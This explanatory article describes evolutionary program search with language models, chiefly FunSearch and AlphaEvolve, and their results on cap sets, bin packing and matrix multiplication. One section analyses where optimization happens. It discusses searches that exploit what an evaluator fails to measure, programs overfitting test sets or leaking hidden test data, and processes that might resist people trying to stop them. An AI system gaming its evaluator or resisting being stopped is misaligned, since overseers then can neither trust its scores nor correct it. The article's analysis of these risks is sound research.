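# Evolutionary code search with language models: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and where the optimization happens

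## The search loop and the question it raises

Evolutionary code search with language models is a method for finding computer programs automatically. A language model writes a candidate program, ordinary code runs and scores it, and programs that score well go back to the model as material for further candidates. The cycle repeats hundreds to millions of times. Most later work starts from two systems built by Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) used FunSearch to improve on the best solutions to a well-studied problem in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports, among other results, a procedure that multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

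Any Google Cloud customer has been able to run AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to an announcement by Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud. The research literature has also grown. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 180 papers on language models that create algorithms.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) gives two conditions for using the method: a program must be able to express the solution, and a computer must be able to run that program safely and measure the result with a reasonably reliable metric. It also helps if the score can reflect partial progress, as it can in many optimization problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) considered theorem proving a poor fit because a half-finished proof has no obvious score.

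### One turn of the cycle

Take an example from Novikov and colleagues: find the largest graph (a network of points and links) that has some given property. The user supplies two things. One is the *evaluator*, code that runs a candidate program, checks whether the graph it builds has the property, and returns the size of the graph as the score. The other is a starting program, which can be crude, even a function that returns a constant. From there the *outer loop*, the ordinary program around the model, takes over:

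```
database.add(start_program, evaluator.score(start_program))
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = database.sample()
    prompt = build_prompt(task, parent, examples)
    proposal = model.generate(prompt)
    scores = evaluator.score(proposal)
    database.add(proposal, scores)
return database.best()
```

The indented lines follow the controller loop that Novikov and colleagues give for AlphaEvolve, with one simplification. AlphaEvolve's model usually returns an edit, which the loop then applies to the parent. One pass through the indented lines produces one *proposal*, and one execution of the whole code is a *run*. If the prompt contained the task but no earlier programs, the same code would do *independent sampling*, which generates many programs from one description and keeps the best.

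| Part | What it keeps between rounds | What it pushes up |
|---|---|---|
| Program database | Valid programs so far, their scores, usually their parentage | Nothing; it is storage |
| Parent selection and prompt building | Nothing; it reads the database anew each round | The share of good programs in the prompt |
| Language model (the *proposer*) | Nothing from earlier calls | Whatever the current prompt asks for, during one call |
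| Evaluator | Nothing; its code stays fixed | Nothing, but it defines the number that counts |
| Outer loop as a whole | The database and the remaining budget | The best score in the database |

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a likely continuation piece by piece. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine which continuations are likely. In FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues use a *frozen model*, whose weights no longer change, and do not train it on the problems they want to solve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve the same way, with all the discovery happening while the model is in use. A frozen model cannot learn from the run, so the same prompt gives each possible answer the same odds on the first day and the last.

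The model also carries nothing over from one call to the next. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems by default produce each candidate in a single request, without tools for running code. Each request is a *bounded episode*, in which the model receives a prompt, writes a program, and the call ends. If that program appears in a later prompt, the model reads it as it would read code written by anyone else.

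The database therefore stores the run's history, and the evaluator defines its goal. The commercial version of AlphaEvolve has the same division. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the models, the program database and the part that builds prompts, while the customer has to write the evaluator. In Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, a run is a persistent record on Google's servers, including the ancestry of every program, and the loop "strictly maximizes" the numbers the evaluator returns. A customer who wants shorter delays must therefore submit the delay with a minus sign, or the loop will search for the slowest code.

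The prompt usually describes the problem and includes an instruction to improve the program, so each call has its own aim. That aim may differ from what the evaluator rewards, and when it does, the programs that score well with the evaluator still become the parents. Google Cloud advertises a feedback loop that lets the system "learn and improve over time", but the part that changes is the stored population of programs.

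This kind of memory is incomplete. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems and found that about 30% of the lines of code added during search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. This repetition is roughly what one would expect from a proposer with no record of past deletions, though prompts that bring back old programs could also cause it.

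The arrangement varies widely between systems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop that fits in one Python script. The loop keeps a single champion program and a history, calls the model once per round, and broke ten circle-packing records at a cost of $28. Peng and colleagues instead keep memory in the model's own context. Their agents do without the bounded episodes common in other designs, and each continues one conversation for the whole search. When the conversation grows too long, the agent writes a summary of failed approaches, findings and its current plan, and continues from that.

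### From random mutation to language models

The cycle is decades older than language models. Genetic programming, as Koza (1997), in *Genetic Programming*, describes it, also runs every program in a population, assigns each a fitness value, picks parents with a probability that depends on fitness, and makes offspring from them. The difference lies in how the offspring come about, because Koza's rules take no account of what the code means. *Crossover* cuts a random piece out of each of two parents and swaps them. One of Koza's examples starts from the formulas

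0.234·Z + X − 0.789  and  Z·Y·(Y + 0.314·Z)

and exchanges 0.234·Z for (Y + 0.314·Z), which gives

Y + 0.314·Z + X − 0.789  and  Z·Y·0.234·Z.

*Mutation* deletes a random piece of one parent and grows a new random piece in its place.

Blind swaps of this kind only work if every possible swap yields a program that runs. So a person must first choose a list of inputs and constants, and a list of functions, each of which must accept anything the others can return. Even division needs a special version that returns, say, zero when the divisor is zero. Choosing these lists takes knowledge of the problem, and the choice limits which programs the search can find.

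Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, replaced the random rules with a language model. They argue that random changes usually break code, while human programmers make several linked changes at once, and that public code repositories hold a huge record of such changes. They used a model trained on edits from that record, each paired with the short message the programmer wrote to describe it. To mutate a program, the outer loop gives the model the program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

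A small test shows the benefit of this. The researchers took a function that should add four bits and return the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it: four wrong variable names and a division by three instead of two. They then measured how often a single mutation fixed every bug. With all five bugs present, ordinary genetic programming never succeeded in 100,000 trials, while the language model sometimes did, even though its 300 million parameters make it very small by present standards. The test probably favors the language model, since programmers often fix wrong variable names in public repositories. Still, a random mutation has to make five independent corrections at once, and its chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of bugs.

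In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues evolved Python programs that build walking robots in a simulated world, with about a million evaluations per run. The task was absent from the model's training data. They also trained the model further on edits that the search had accepted, and performance rose. FunSearch did not include this further training. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* criticizes the field for treating the model as a "static generator" in this way, and proposes updating the model while the search runs.

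### Where is the optimizer?

Scores go up during a run, and the run produces a program that nobody wrote by hand. Which part of the system is doing the optimizing, and is this the kind of optimization that worries safety researchers?

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve papers describe the model's role quite differently. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that FunSearch's model makes little use of context about the problem, and they see it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Novikov and colleagues describe a larger role for the model in AlphaEvolve, where it uses information about earlier solutions to propose improvements, and they report that better models produce better results.

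The terminology doesn't establish where the optimization happens either. Peran and colleagues distinguish "direct optimization", where the model itself acts as the optimizer, from evolutionary program search, where it serves as a mutation operator. But in their leading example of direct optimization, a loop gives the model past solutions with their scores and prompts it for better ones, which is nearly what AlphaEvolve does with programs. The labels depend more on whether the product is a single answer or a reusable algorithm than on where the optimization happens. A rising score is also inconclusive because, as Pelleriti and colleagues point out, it can reflect a new algorithm, the retuning of an old one, a recombination of ideas the model already had, or a program that has adapted to quirks of the evaluator.

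Optimization by itself is fairly harmless. A chess engine optimizes extremely hard for a goal but can only make legal moves, and a thermostat regulates temperature in any weather but controls only one switch. Trouble becomes likely when three features are combined.

**Strong pressure on an incomplete score.** *Selection pressure* is how strongly the loop favours high-scoring programs over what the model would produce without selection. Almost any score leaves out part of what its author wants, and the omission matters more as selection pressure increases. InfoQ (2026) warns users of AlphaEvolve that the search "will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure", for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in cases the tests don't cover. Milder forms of this are common. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had done well on the public tests of programming contests and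 rescored them on the private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

Koza's formulas can add and multiply, but they cannot open a file. A language model writes programs in ordinary programming languages, and these programs can use any library available on the machine. This frees the search from hand-picked building blocks, but it also removes a limit on how a program can get its score. Peng and colleagues therefore withhold a candidate program's printed output and full error messages from their agents, because the program could use them to reveal information about the hidden test data.

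**Persistence against obstacles.** A process is persistent if it tries another route when one is blocked. Google's service allows a run up to 100,000 programs and seven days, and a failed program uses only its share of that budget. In a stronger form of persistence, the obstacle is a person who wants to stop or redirect the process, and the process works against that person. Neither retrying after failures nor a lack of controls is evidence of this resistance. *EvoMaestro* observes that most existing systems give experts little support for steering a run, but that is a fact about their interfaces.

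These features could come together in several places, and the precautions depend on where. The outer loop lasts for the whole run and does the selecting, although its code may be only a page long and contains no knowledge of the problem. If the features come together there, the evaluator and the budget need watching. The model has the knowledge and the range of means. If the danger is in the model, its training matters more than the loop around it, and one has to explain how an aim could survive from one bounded episode to the next.

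The optimization may also happen in the *evolved program*, the code that a run produces, because that program can itself be an optimizer. For many of their mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved search programs. Each program received the best construction so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. Such a program keeps searching after the model call that wrote it has ended, and anyone who keeps the code can run it again without the model or the loop.

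Or the features might belong only to the whole system, with the loop providing persistence, the model providing the means and the evaluator providing a flawed target. In that case, someone could inspect each part separately and find nothing wrong.

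## FunSearch on cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch is a good place to start looking for the optimizer because its parts do very different jobs. The language model writes one short function at a time with little other context, while ordinary code stores the programs and selects among them. The paper that Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2023 is mainly a case report. It shows that such a search can improve on published mathematics, but successes alone are weak evidence about which part deserves the credit. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that people were giving the language model far too much credit.

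### How a run works

The user writes nearly all of the program. A fixed *skeleton* contains the general procedure and calls one function, which is the only part the model may rewrite. For both cap sets and bin packing, the skeleton is greedy. At each step it takes the option that the function scores highest, and it never revises an earlier choice.

Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function. The outer loop sorts them by score and renames the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`. It then adds the header of an empty `priority_v2`, and the model continues the pattern by writing the function's body. The model was Codey, a code-writing model built on Google's PaLM 2.

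Davis's main objection to this prompt is that the model is never told what problem it is working on, so even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability couldn't use that ability in its place. This is slightly overstated, because the cap set skeleton opens with the line "Finds large cap sets", and the published recipe for building prompts keeps that line. But the model can't see the greedy procedure that will call its function, or either parent's score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't really disagree with Davis here. They too see the model as a source of variety and occasional good ideas, and they credit the evolutionary loop with turning its small improvements into a discovery.

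Evaluators run every proposal in a sandbox without internet access. They discard programs that crash, break the rules of the problem, run too long (the limit for cap sets was 30 seconds) or merely call one of their predecessors. The rest go into the program database, which is divided into ten *islands*, populations that evolve separately. For each prompt, the loop picks an island at random and takes both parents from it. Every four hours, it clears out stuck searches by emptying the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarting each from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island.

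Inside an island, the loop groups programs into clusters. Two programs belong to the same cluster if they have the same scores on every test input, so a hundred variants that behave alike can't crowd out one that behaves differently. The loop chooses among clusters by *Boltzmann selection*, which gives cluster i the probability

```
P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),    T = T0 · (1 − (n mod N) / N)
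```

Here s_i is the cluster's score, and the sum runs over all clusters on the island. The *temperature* T determines how much a difference in score matters. A cluster that scores d points higher than another is exp(d/T) times as likely to supply a parent. The temperature depends on n, the number of programs the island has stored. It starts at T0 = 0.1, falls linearly toward zero as the island stores N = 30,000 programs, then returns to T0 and the cycle repeats. As the temperature falls, selection favors higher-scoring clusters more strongly. A cluster that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent at the start of a cycle and 7.4 times as likely halfway through.

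If the score is the number of vectors in a set, a cluster with one more vector than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be selected, even at the highest temperature. Selection within an island then almost always picks the best cluster, so much of the variety has to come from the separate islands and the randomness of the language model.

Within a cluster, FunSearch is more likely to select shorter programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this bias is key to handling large problems, since a few lines of code can generate a construction with more than 200,000 vectors. Davis replies that brevity can't be the explanation, because a brute-force program that finds the true optimum is also short (about 40 lines) but would take far too long to run. Davis is right about such programs, but the evaluators' time limit removes them, so the surviving programs are both short and fast.

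A typical experiment used 15 copies of the model and 150 evaluators, and needed on the order of a million proposals to reach its results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an experiment with two million proposals costs $800 to $1,400. Progress is very uneven. Davis obtained figures from the team for the best run on one problem, in which the first 5% or so of the model calls brought 94% of the gain. The starting function scored 1,161 points below the optimum. The gap was 468 points after 840 calls and 75 after 88,548, and it closed after 1,732,100.

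### A larger cap set

The first problem concerns vectors, here lists of n numbers that are each 0, 1 or 2. Addition works modulo 3, so 1 + 2 gives 0. A *cap set* is a collection of such vectors in which no three different ones add up to zero in every position. Geometrically, no three lie on a line. With n = 2 the vectors form a grid of nine points, and the four crosses are a cap set:

```
y = 2    .    .    .
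y = 1    X    X    .
y = 0    X    X    .
        x=0  x=1  x=2
```

Lines wrap around the edges of the grid. The points (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2) are on one line because their first coordinates add up to 3, as do their second coordinates, and 3 counts as 0. That rules out (2,2) as a fifth member, and each of the other empty points also completes a line with two crosses. The maximum in two dimensions is four. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112.

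FunSearch's skeleton uses the evolved function to compute a priority for every vector, then goes through the vectors from highest priority to lowest and adds each one that doesn't complete a line. The search therefore only has to find a better order. It began with a function that always returns zero. Ties go in dictionary order, so with this function the skeleton collects exactly the vectors without a 2. There are 2ⁿ of them, which is four in two dimensions and 256 in eight.

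The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 members until FunSearch found one with 512, in 4 of 140 runs. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that a claim of this kind is equivalent to the existence of one finite object, so anyone can verify it. To do so, they check for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set that the third point on the pair's line is missing from the set. The skeleton ensures that a bad priority function produces a small cap set, never an invalid one, so a proposal has few ways to score well without doing the task.

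Davis was surprised that Romera-Paredes and colleagues used such a simple skeleton and suggested giving the function more information, such as the set built so far. The team had tried functions that made more sophisticated use of this information but got no better results.

The researchers then used the program to work out the set's structure. The first 128 vectors the program chose contained no zeros, which the researchers noticed only because those vectors came first. The code also checked whether the numbers in certain positions matched those in the mirror-image positions. From these clues they wrote a short explicit construction of the set, and they saw that it resembled the Hill cap, the classical 112-member set in six dimensions.

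Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, showed that a simple lifting procedure turns the Hill cap into FunSearch's set, up to a linear change of coordinates. A mathematician could therefore have built the 512-member set from known material, though apparently nobody had. It was still the largest known in eight dimensions in November 2026. In nine dimensions FunSearch had only matched the record of 1,082, which Holden raised to 1,104 with a set that contains two copies of FunSearch's eight-dimensional set as layers. Davis professed not to know whether mathematicians would care about FunSearch's result, but at least some did. *Greedy capsets* (Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch, 2025) took FunSearch's set as the current best and studied the opposite procedure, which starts with all points and removes those on the most lines.

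### From one set to a growth rate

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows than about any single dimension. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the *capacity* is the value that cₙ^(1/n) approaches as n increases, roughly the factor by which each added dimension multiplies the maximum. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity. The 512-member set gives 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181, below the Hill cap's 2.196 and well below the record at the time. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had set that record at 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades.

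To beat it, the team searched for *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set also consists of vectors of 0s, 1s and 2s. Each vector has w nonzero entries, no two vectors have them in the same positions, and any three vectors must have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. A full-size set uses every possible choice of positions. In three of five runs, FunSearch found a full-size set for n = 12 and w = 7, which has 792 vectors and raises the bound to 2.2184. A conventional solver failed on this case, even with constraints Tyrrell had designed by hand and 1,024 copies running for at least 50 hours each.

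The researchers then read the code. The function looped over the twelve positions, but it used only the remainder of each position number after division by 4, and it compared only entries four or eight places apart. So it treated the positions as four groups of three. To see this more clearly, the researchers ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for every vector that got a high priority but failed to enter the set, which gave a longer but more revealing function. They checked the set itself and found that rotating the entries within any of the four groups leaves it unchanged.

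They rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. Each group of three entries then needs one of seven symbols, so in 24 dimensions the loop ranks at most 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) candidates instead of 3²⁴ (about 280 billion). The narrower search produced a full-size set in 15 dimensions and a partial one with 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions, which brought the bound to 2.2202.

Davis finds this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives "99.99% of the credit" for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the cap set expert on the team. About four fifths of the total gain came after people had narrowed the search, but they did so by generalizing from a symmetry in an example the search had found. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the full-size sets in 12 dimensions have this symmetry, yet all three successful runs ended on one that does. A plausible reason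 is that symmetric sets need less code, since the model tends to write short, regular code and the loop favors shorter programs.

Later work has improved on FunSearch's lower bound for the capacity. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, lists two intermediate improvements, to 2.2203 by another program search and to 2.22175 by the mathematician Naslund, and proves a bound of 2.2292. Lu's gain over FunSearch is about four times FunSearch's gain over Tyrrell. Lu uses a different kind of construction, which starts from a family of 352 sets that mathematicians published in 1997. All of these lower bounds are far below the best upper bound, 2.7551. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that for every cap set there is one with a higher growth rate in some higher dimension, so no single cap set attains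 the capacity.

### Bin packing

In the bin packing problem, items of various sizes have to go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives. A common rule is *best fit*, which puts the item into the fullest bin that still has room. Another rule, *first fit*, uses the first bin with room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that scores the bins.

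One set of test problems has bins of capacity 150 and items between 20 and 100. The best evolved rule for it is a list of eleven cases that depend only on the space left after the item goes in. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what it amounts to. If some bin would have 7 or less left, use it. Otherwise take the first bin that would have more than 21 left, and open a new one if necessary. Suppose that items of size 70, 62, 80 and 88 arrive:

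| Item | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Bin 1, 80 left | Bin 1, 80 left |
| 62 | Bin 1, 18 left | Bin 2, 88 left |
| 80 | Bin 2, 70 left | Bin 1, full |
| 88 | Bin 3, 62 left | Bin 2, full |

Best fit puts the 62 next to the 70, leaving a gap of 18 that no item can fill. The evolved rule scores that placement 0.98 and an empty bin 0.99, so it opens a second bin, leaving room in both for later items that may fit better. If the 62 had been the last item, the evolved rule would have used two bins where best fit needed one. Opening the extra bin helps only when many items follow, and in tests by Herrmann and Pallez best fit did better on average below about 90 items.

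Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeded a lower bound on the number any packing would need. OR1 to OR4 are standard benchmarks with 120 to 1,000 items of the sizes above. The other items have sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles those in many real scheduling problems. FunSearch evolved a separate rule for these items.

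| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The last row rests on a single instance, but the effect is not luck, since all ten runs on the Weibull problem beat both standard rules. The evolved rules also had to work on larger problems than those in training, though with item sizes drawn from the same distribution. They turned out to be fragile when that distribution changed.

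In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five evolved rules with five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and FunSearch's eleven-case rule second. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one with items from a Weibull distribution with different parameters. Its average excess was 113.21%, against 5.85% for best fit, but it kept its large advantage on the distribution it had evolved for.

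The evaluator worked as intended in this case. It measured performance on one kind of instance, and the search found a rule that performed well on that kind. The search had started from best fit, but the new rule lost best fit's all-round reliability because the score did not reward reliability.

Reading the code helped much less here than with the cap sets. The Weibull rule subtracts from each bin's score the score of its neighbor in the list, and Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to work out the effect. Roughly, the rule takes a perfect fit when one exists and otherwise avoids leaving less than about 20 in free space, a number that appears nowhere in the code. They condensed both evolved rules into a simple one with two adjustable thresholds. With the best thresholds, it uses 0.71% fewer bins than the eleven-case rule and 0.12% fewer than the Weibull rule, and the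 tuning takes minutes on a laptop. They conclude that "mathematical discovery" is the wrong term, especially since they found no earlier work on these particular distributions. That seems fair for bin packing, but they found their rule by studying FunSearch's, and they concede that knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped.

Davis also asked whether the published problems were selected from a larger set that the team had tried. The team reported gains on two problems besides cap sets and bin packing, one in combinatorics and one in information theory, but it gave no list of failures, so the question remains open. Davis ranked FunSearch among the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics and saw essentially no reason to expect practical uses from related techniques. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, has since produced a scheduling rule that Google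 uses in its data centers, which counts against that forecast. But AlphaEvolve's prompts give the model much more information about the task, which removes the limitation that Davis had found strangest.

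## AlphaEvolve on open mathematical problems

FunSearch's language model completed one short function from a prompt that didn't describe the function's purpose. AlphaEvolve's model can be given the problem statement, earlier programs and their scores, and it can edit a whole file, so it is harder to regard as a source of random variation. AlphaEvolve has beaten published records on many more problems than FunSearch did, but the two systems differ in so many respects that the results alone don't show which difference mattered.

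### A larger loop

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems roughly as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Scoring one proposal | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The best available, with a benefit from better ones |
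| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Task, earlier programs, scores and other feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

The user marks the parts of the file that may change with special comments. The prompt contains the current program and several earlier ones, each with its scores, and any background the user wants to add, including whole papers. The model returns a list of edits, each made up of a passage copied exactly from the current program and the text that should replace it. The outer loop finds each passage and replaces it, so a single proposal can change a formula and a related setting 100 lines further down without the model retyping everything in between. For short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

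AlphaEvolve gets many proposals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, and occasional better ones from Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but stronger. Users can also have a model suggest instructions and context for the prompt, which the loop stores in a second database and evolves alongside the programs.

AlphaEvolve scores programs in stages, from easy tests to hard ones, and a program that does badly at one stage doesn't advance to the next. This saves a lot of computing, because a full evaluation can take on the order of 100 hours of processor time. For qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, the user can have a language model grade the programs, so the goal of the search depends partly on a model's judgment. Novikov and colleagues also found that using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suspect that programs that excel by different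 standards have different structures, and that showing the model these programs together leads to more varied proposals.

The program database combines islands, as in FunSearch, with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one in each cell. A mediocre program therefore survives if no other program in its cell is better. Novikov and colleagues don't publish the selection rule, so outsiders can't calculate how much a difference in score affects a program's chance of becoming a parent, as they can for FunSearch.

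### From 49 multiplications to 48

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, since each of the four entries in the result is a sum of two products. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write it like this, apart from the names of the products:

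```
m1 = a11 · (b12 − b22)             c11 = m5 + m4 − m2 + m6
m2 = (a11 + a12) · b22             c12 = m1 + m2
m3 = (a21 + a22) · b11             c21 = m6 + m3
m4 = (a12 − a22) · (b21 + b22)     c22 = m5 + m7 + m1 − m3
m5 = (a11 + a22) · (b11 + b22)
m6 = a22 · (b21 − b11)
m7 = (a21 − a11) · (b11 + b12)
```

In c12, for example, the two a11·b22 terms cancel, leaving the correct value, a11·b12 + a12·b22. The method uses one fewer multiplication but 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4. This is worthwhile when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far more computation than adding them. The formulas work for matrix entries because they never swap the order of an a and a b.

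A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so Strassen's method needs seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 in total. The standard method takes 64. Applying Strassen's method repeatedly to larger matrices gives a number of operations that grows like n^(log₂ 7), about n^2.807. A 4 × 4 method with 48 multiplications can also be repeated and gives n^(log₄ 48), about n^2.792. The saving grows with the size of the matrices and reaches about 12% of the multiplications at 4,096 rows, which take six levels of repetition. Some 4 × 4 methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but Novikov and colleagues set them aside because they can't be repeated on larger matrices.

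Every repeatable method of this kind has the form

```
A·B = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + L₂(A)·R₂(B)·P₂ + … + L_r(A)·R_r(B)·P_r
```

Here L₁(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, R₁(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and P₁ is a matrix of weights that distributes their product over the entries of the result. Each term requires one multiplication. The smallest number of terms that works is the *rank* of the matrix multiplication tensor, a three-dimensional table of which products of entries belong in which entry of the result. For 4 × 4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. A method with 48 terms has 2,304 weights, which must reproduce all 4,096 cells exactly.

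AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights instead of searching for them directly. The initial program used a standard method that begins with random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes from many random starts. For each size, it recorded the lowest rank the program reached and the share of starts that reached it. The share is useful because rank is a whole number and seldom falls. Without it, a program that reaches rank 49 in half of its starts would score the same as one that reaches it in one start out of 100, even though the first is a better program to evolve further.

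A program like this ends up near a solution, with a weight of 0.4998 instead of 0.5, for example. That isn't enough, because some tensors can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer terms than any exact method needs. The evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer and accepts a method only if the rounded version is exact. The researchers also asked for nearly whole weights in the prompt. The program that found the new methods penalizes weights that are far from integers and half-integers. It also adds random noise, overwrites some weights at random to encourage exploration, and discourages very large values. AlphaEvolve reached this program from the starting one in 15 mutations.

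Novikov and colleagues improved on the best known rank for 14 matrix sizes. For example, multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix went from 66 multiplications to 63, while 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices stayed at 23 and 93. The 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices has complex weights. It also works for matrices of real numbers, but a complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the saving is lost. The starting program already used complex numbers, so people had chosen to search for methods with complex weights.

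Dumas and colleagues removed the restriction within weeks. A change of coordinates turns one method into another with the same number of multiplications, and they found a change that makes all the weights rational. Their version works in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. They found this version by studying the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's method, and saw that 32 symmetries generate all 48 terms from two. As with FunSearch's cap sets, the search found a highly symmetric object although nobody had asked for symmetry. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to reach 48 over the complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues cite an earlier announcement of a similar result, so it is not entirely clear who was first.

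A later version, described in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), needs 48 multiplications and 204 other operations. The usual method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, so the 48-multiplication method takes more work for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. In November 2026, 48 was still the lowest known rank in the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue. The research group Epoch AI lists 47 as an open problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* and says few people believe 48 is the best possible.

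Other methods have made much more progress on the larger question of how slowly the number of operations can grow for very large matrices. AlphaEvolve's 2.792 was never a record for the exponent that measures this growth, since theorists had reached values below 2.4 decades earlier with methods that help only for enormous matrices. In 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof that works over every field, meaning any number system with the usual four operations, including finite ones. A second OpenAI paper, with a partly machine-checked proof, gives 9/4 as the exact value, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). These statements cover all matrix sizes, so an evaluator that tests programs on particular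 sizes can't establish them.

### Sixty-seven problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They picked the problems themselves, so these rates are weak evidence of how it would do on mathematical problems in general.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a longer study published in November 2025, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, some solved and some open. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao. They report every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly; Davis had noted the lack of such a list for FunSearch. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems, improved on it in several, and fell short of it on some.

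One of the problems is to choose a distribution on an interval of length 1/2 so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a probability density with the lowest possible peak. The uniform distribution gives a peak of 2. A better choice gives π/2, about 1.571, which mathematicians once conjectured to be optimal. The best known value before AlphaEvolve was 1.5099, and Novikov and colleagues report 1.5053. The peak for any single distribution is an upper bound on the lowest possible peak. Proving a lower bound, the best of which was 1.28, requires an argument about all distributions. AlphaEvolve is built to find examples, so for most problems it could work on only one of the two bounds.

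For this problem Georgiev and colleagues used what they call *search mode*, in which the evolved program is a timed search for a better construction, as in the work of Novikov and colleagues. This gave much better results than asking for a construction directly. One model call can lead to many minutes of ordinary computing, during which the evolved program may try a huge number of constructions without passing them to the model or the program database. This may partly explain why AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. In FunSearch's cap set experiments each proposal had 30 seconds to build one set, whereas AlphaEvolve's search programs often had 1,000 seconds to look for a better construction.

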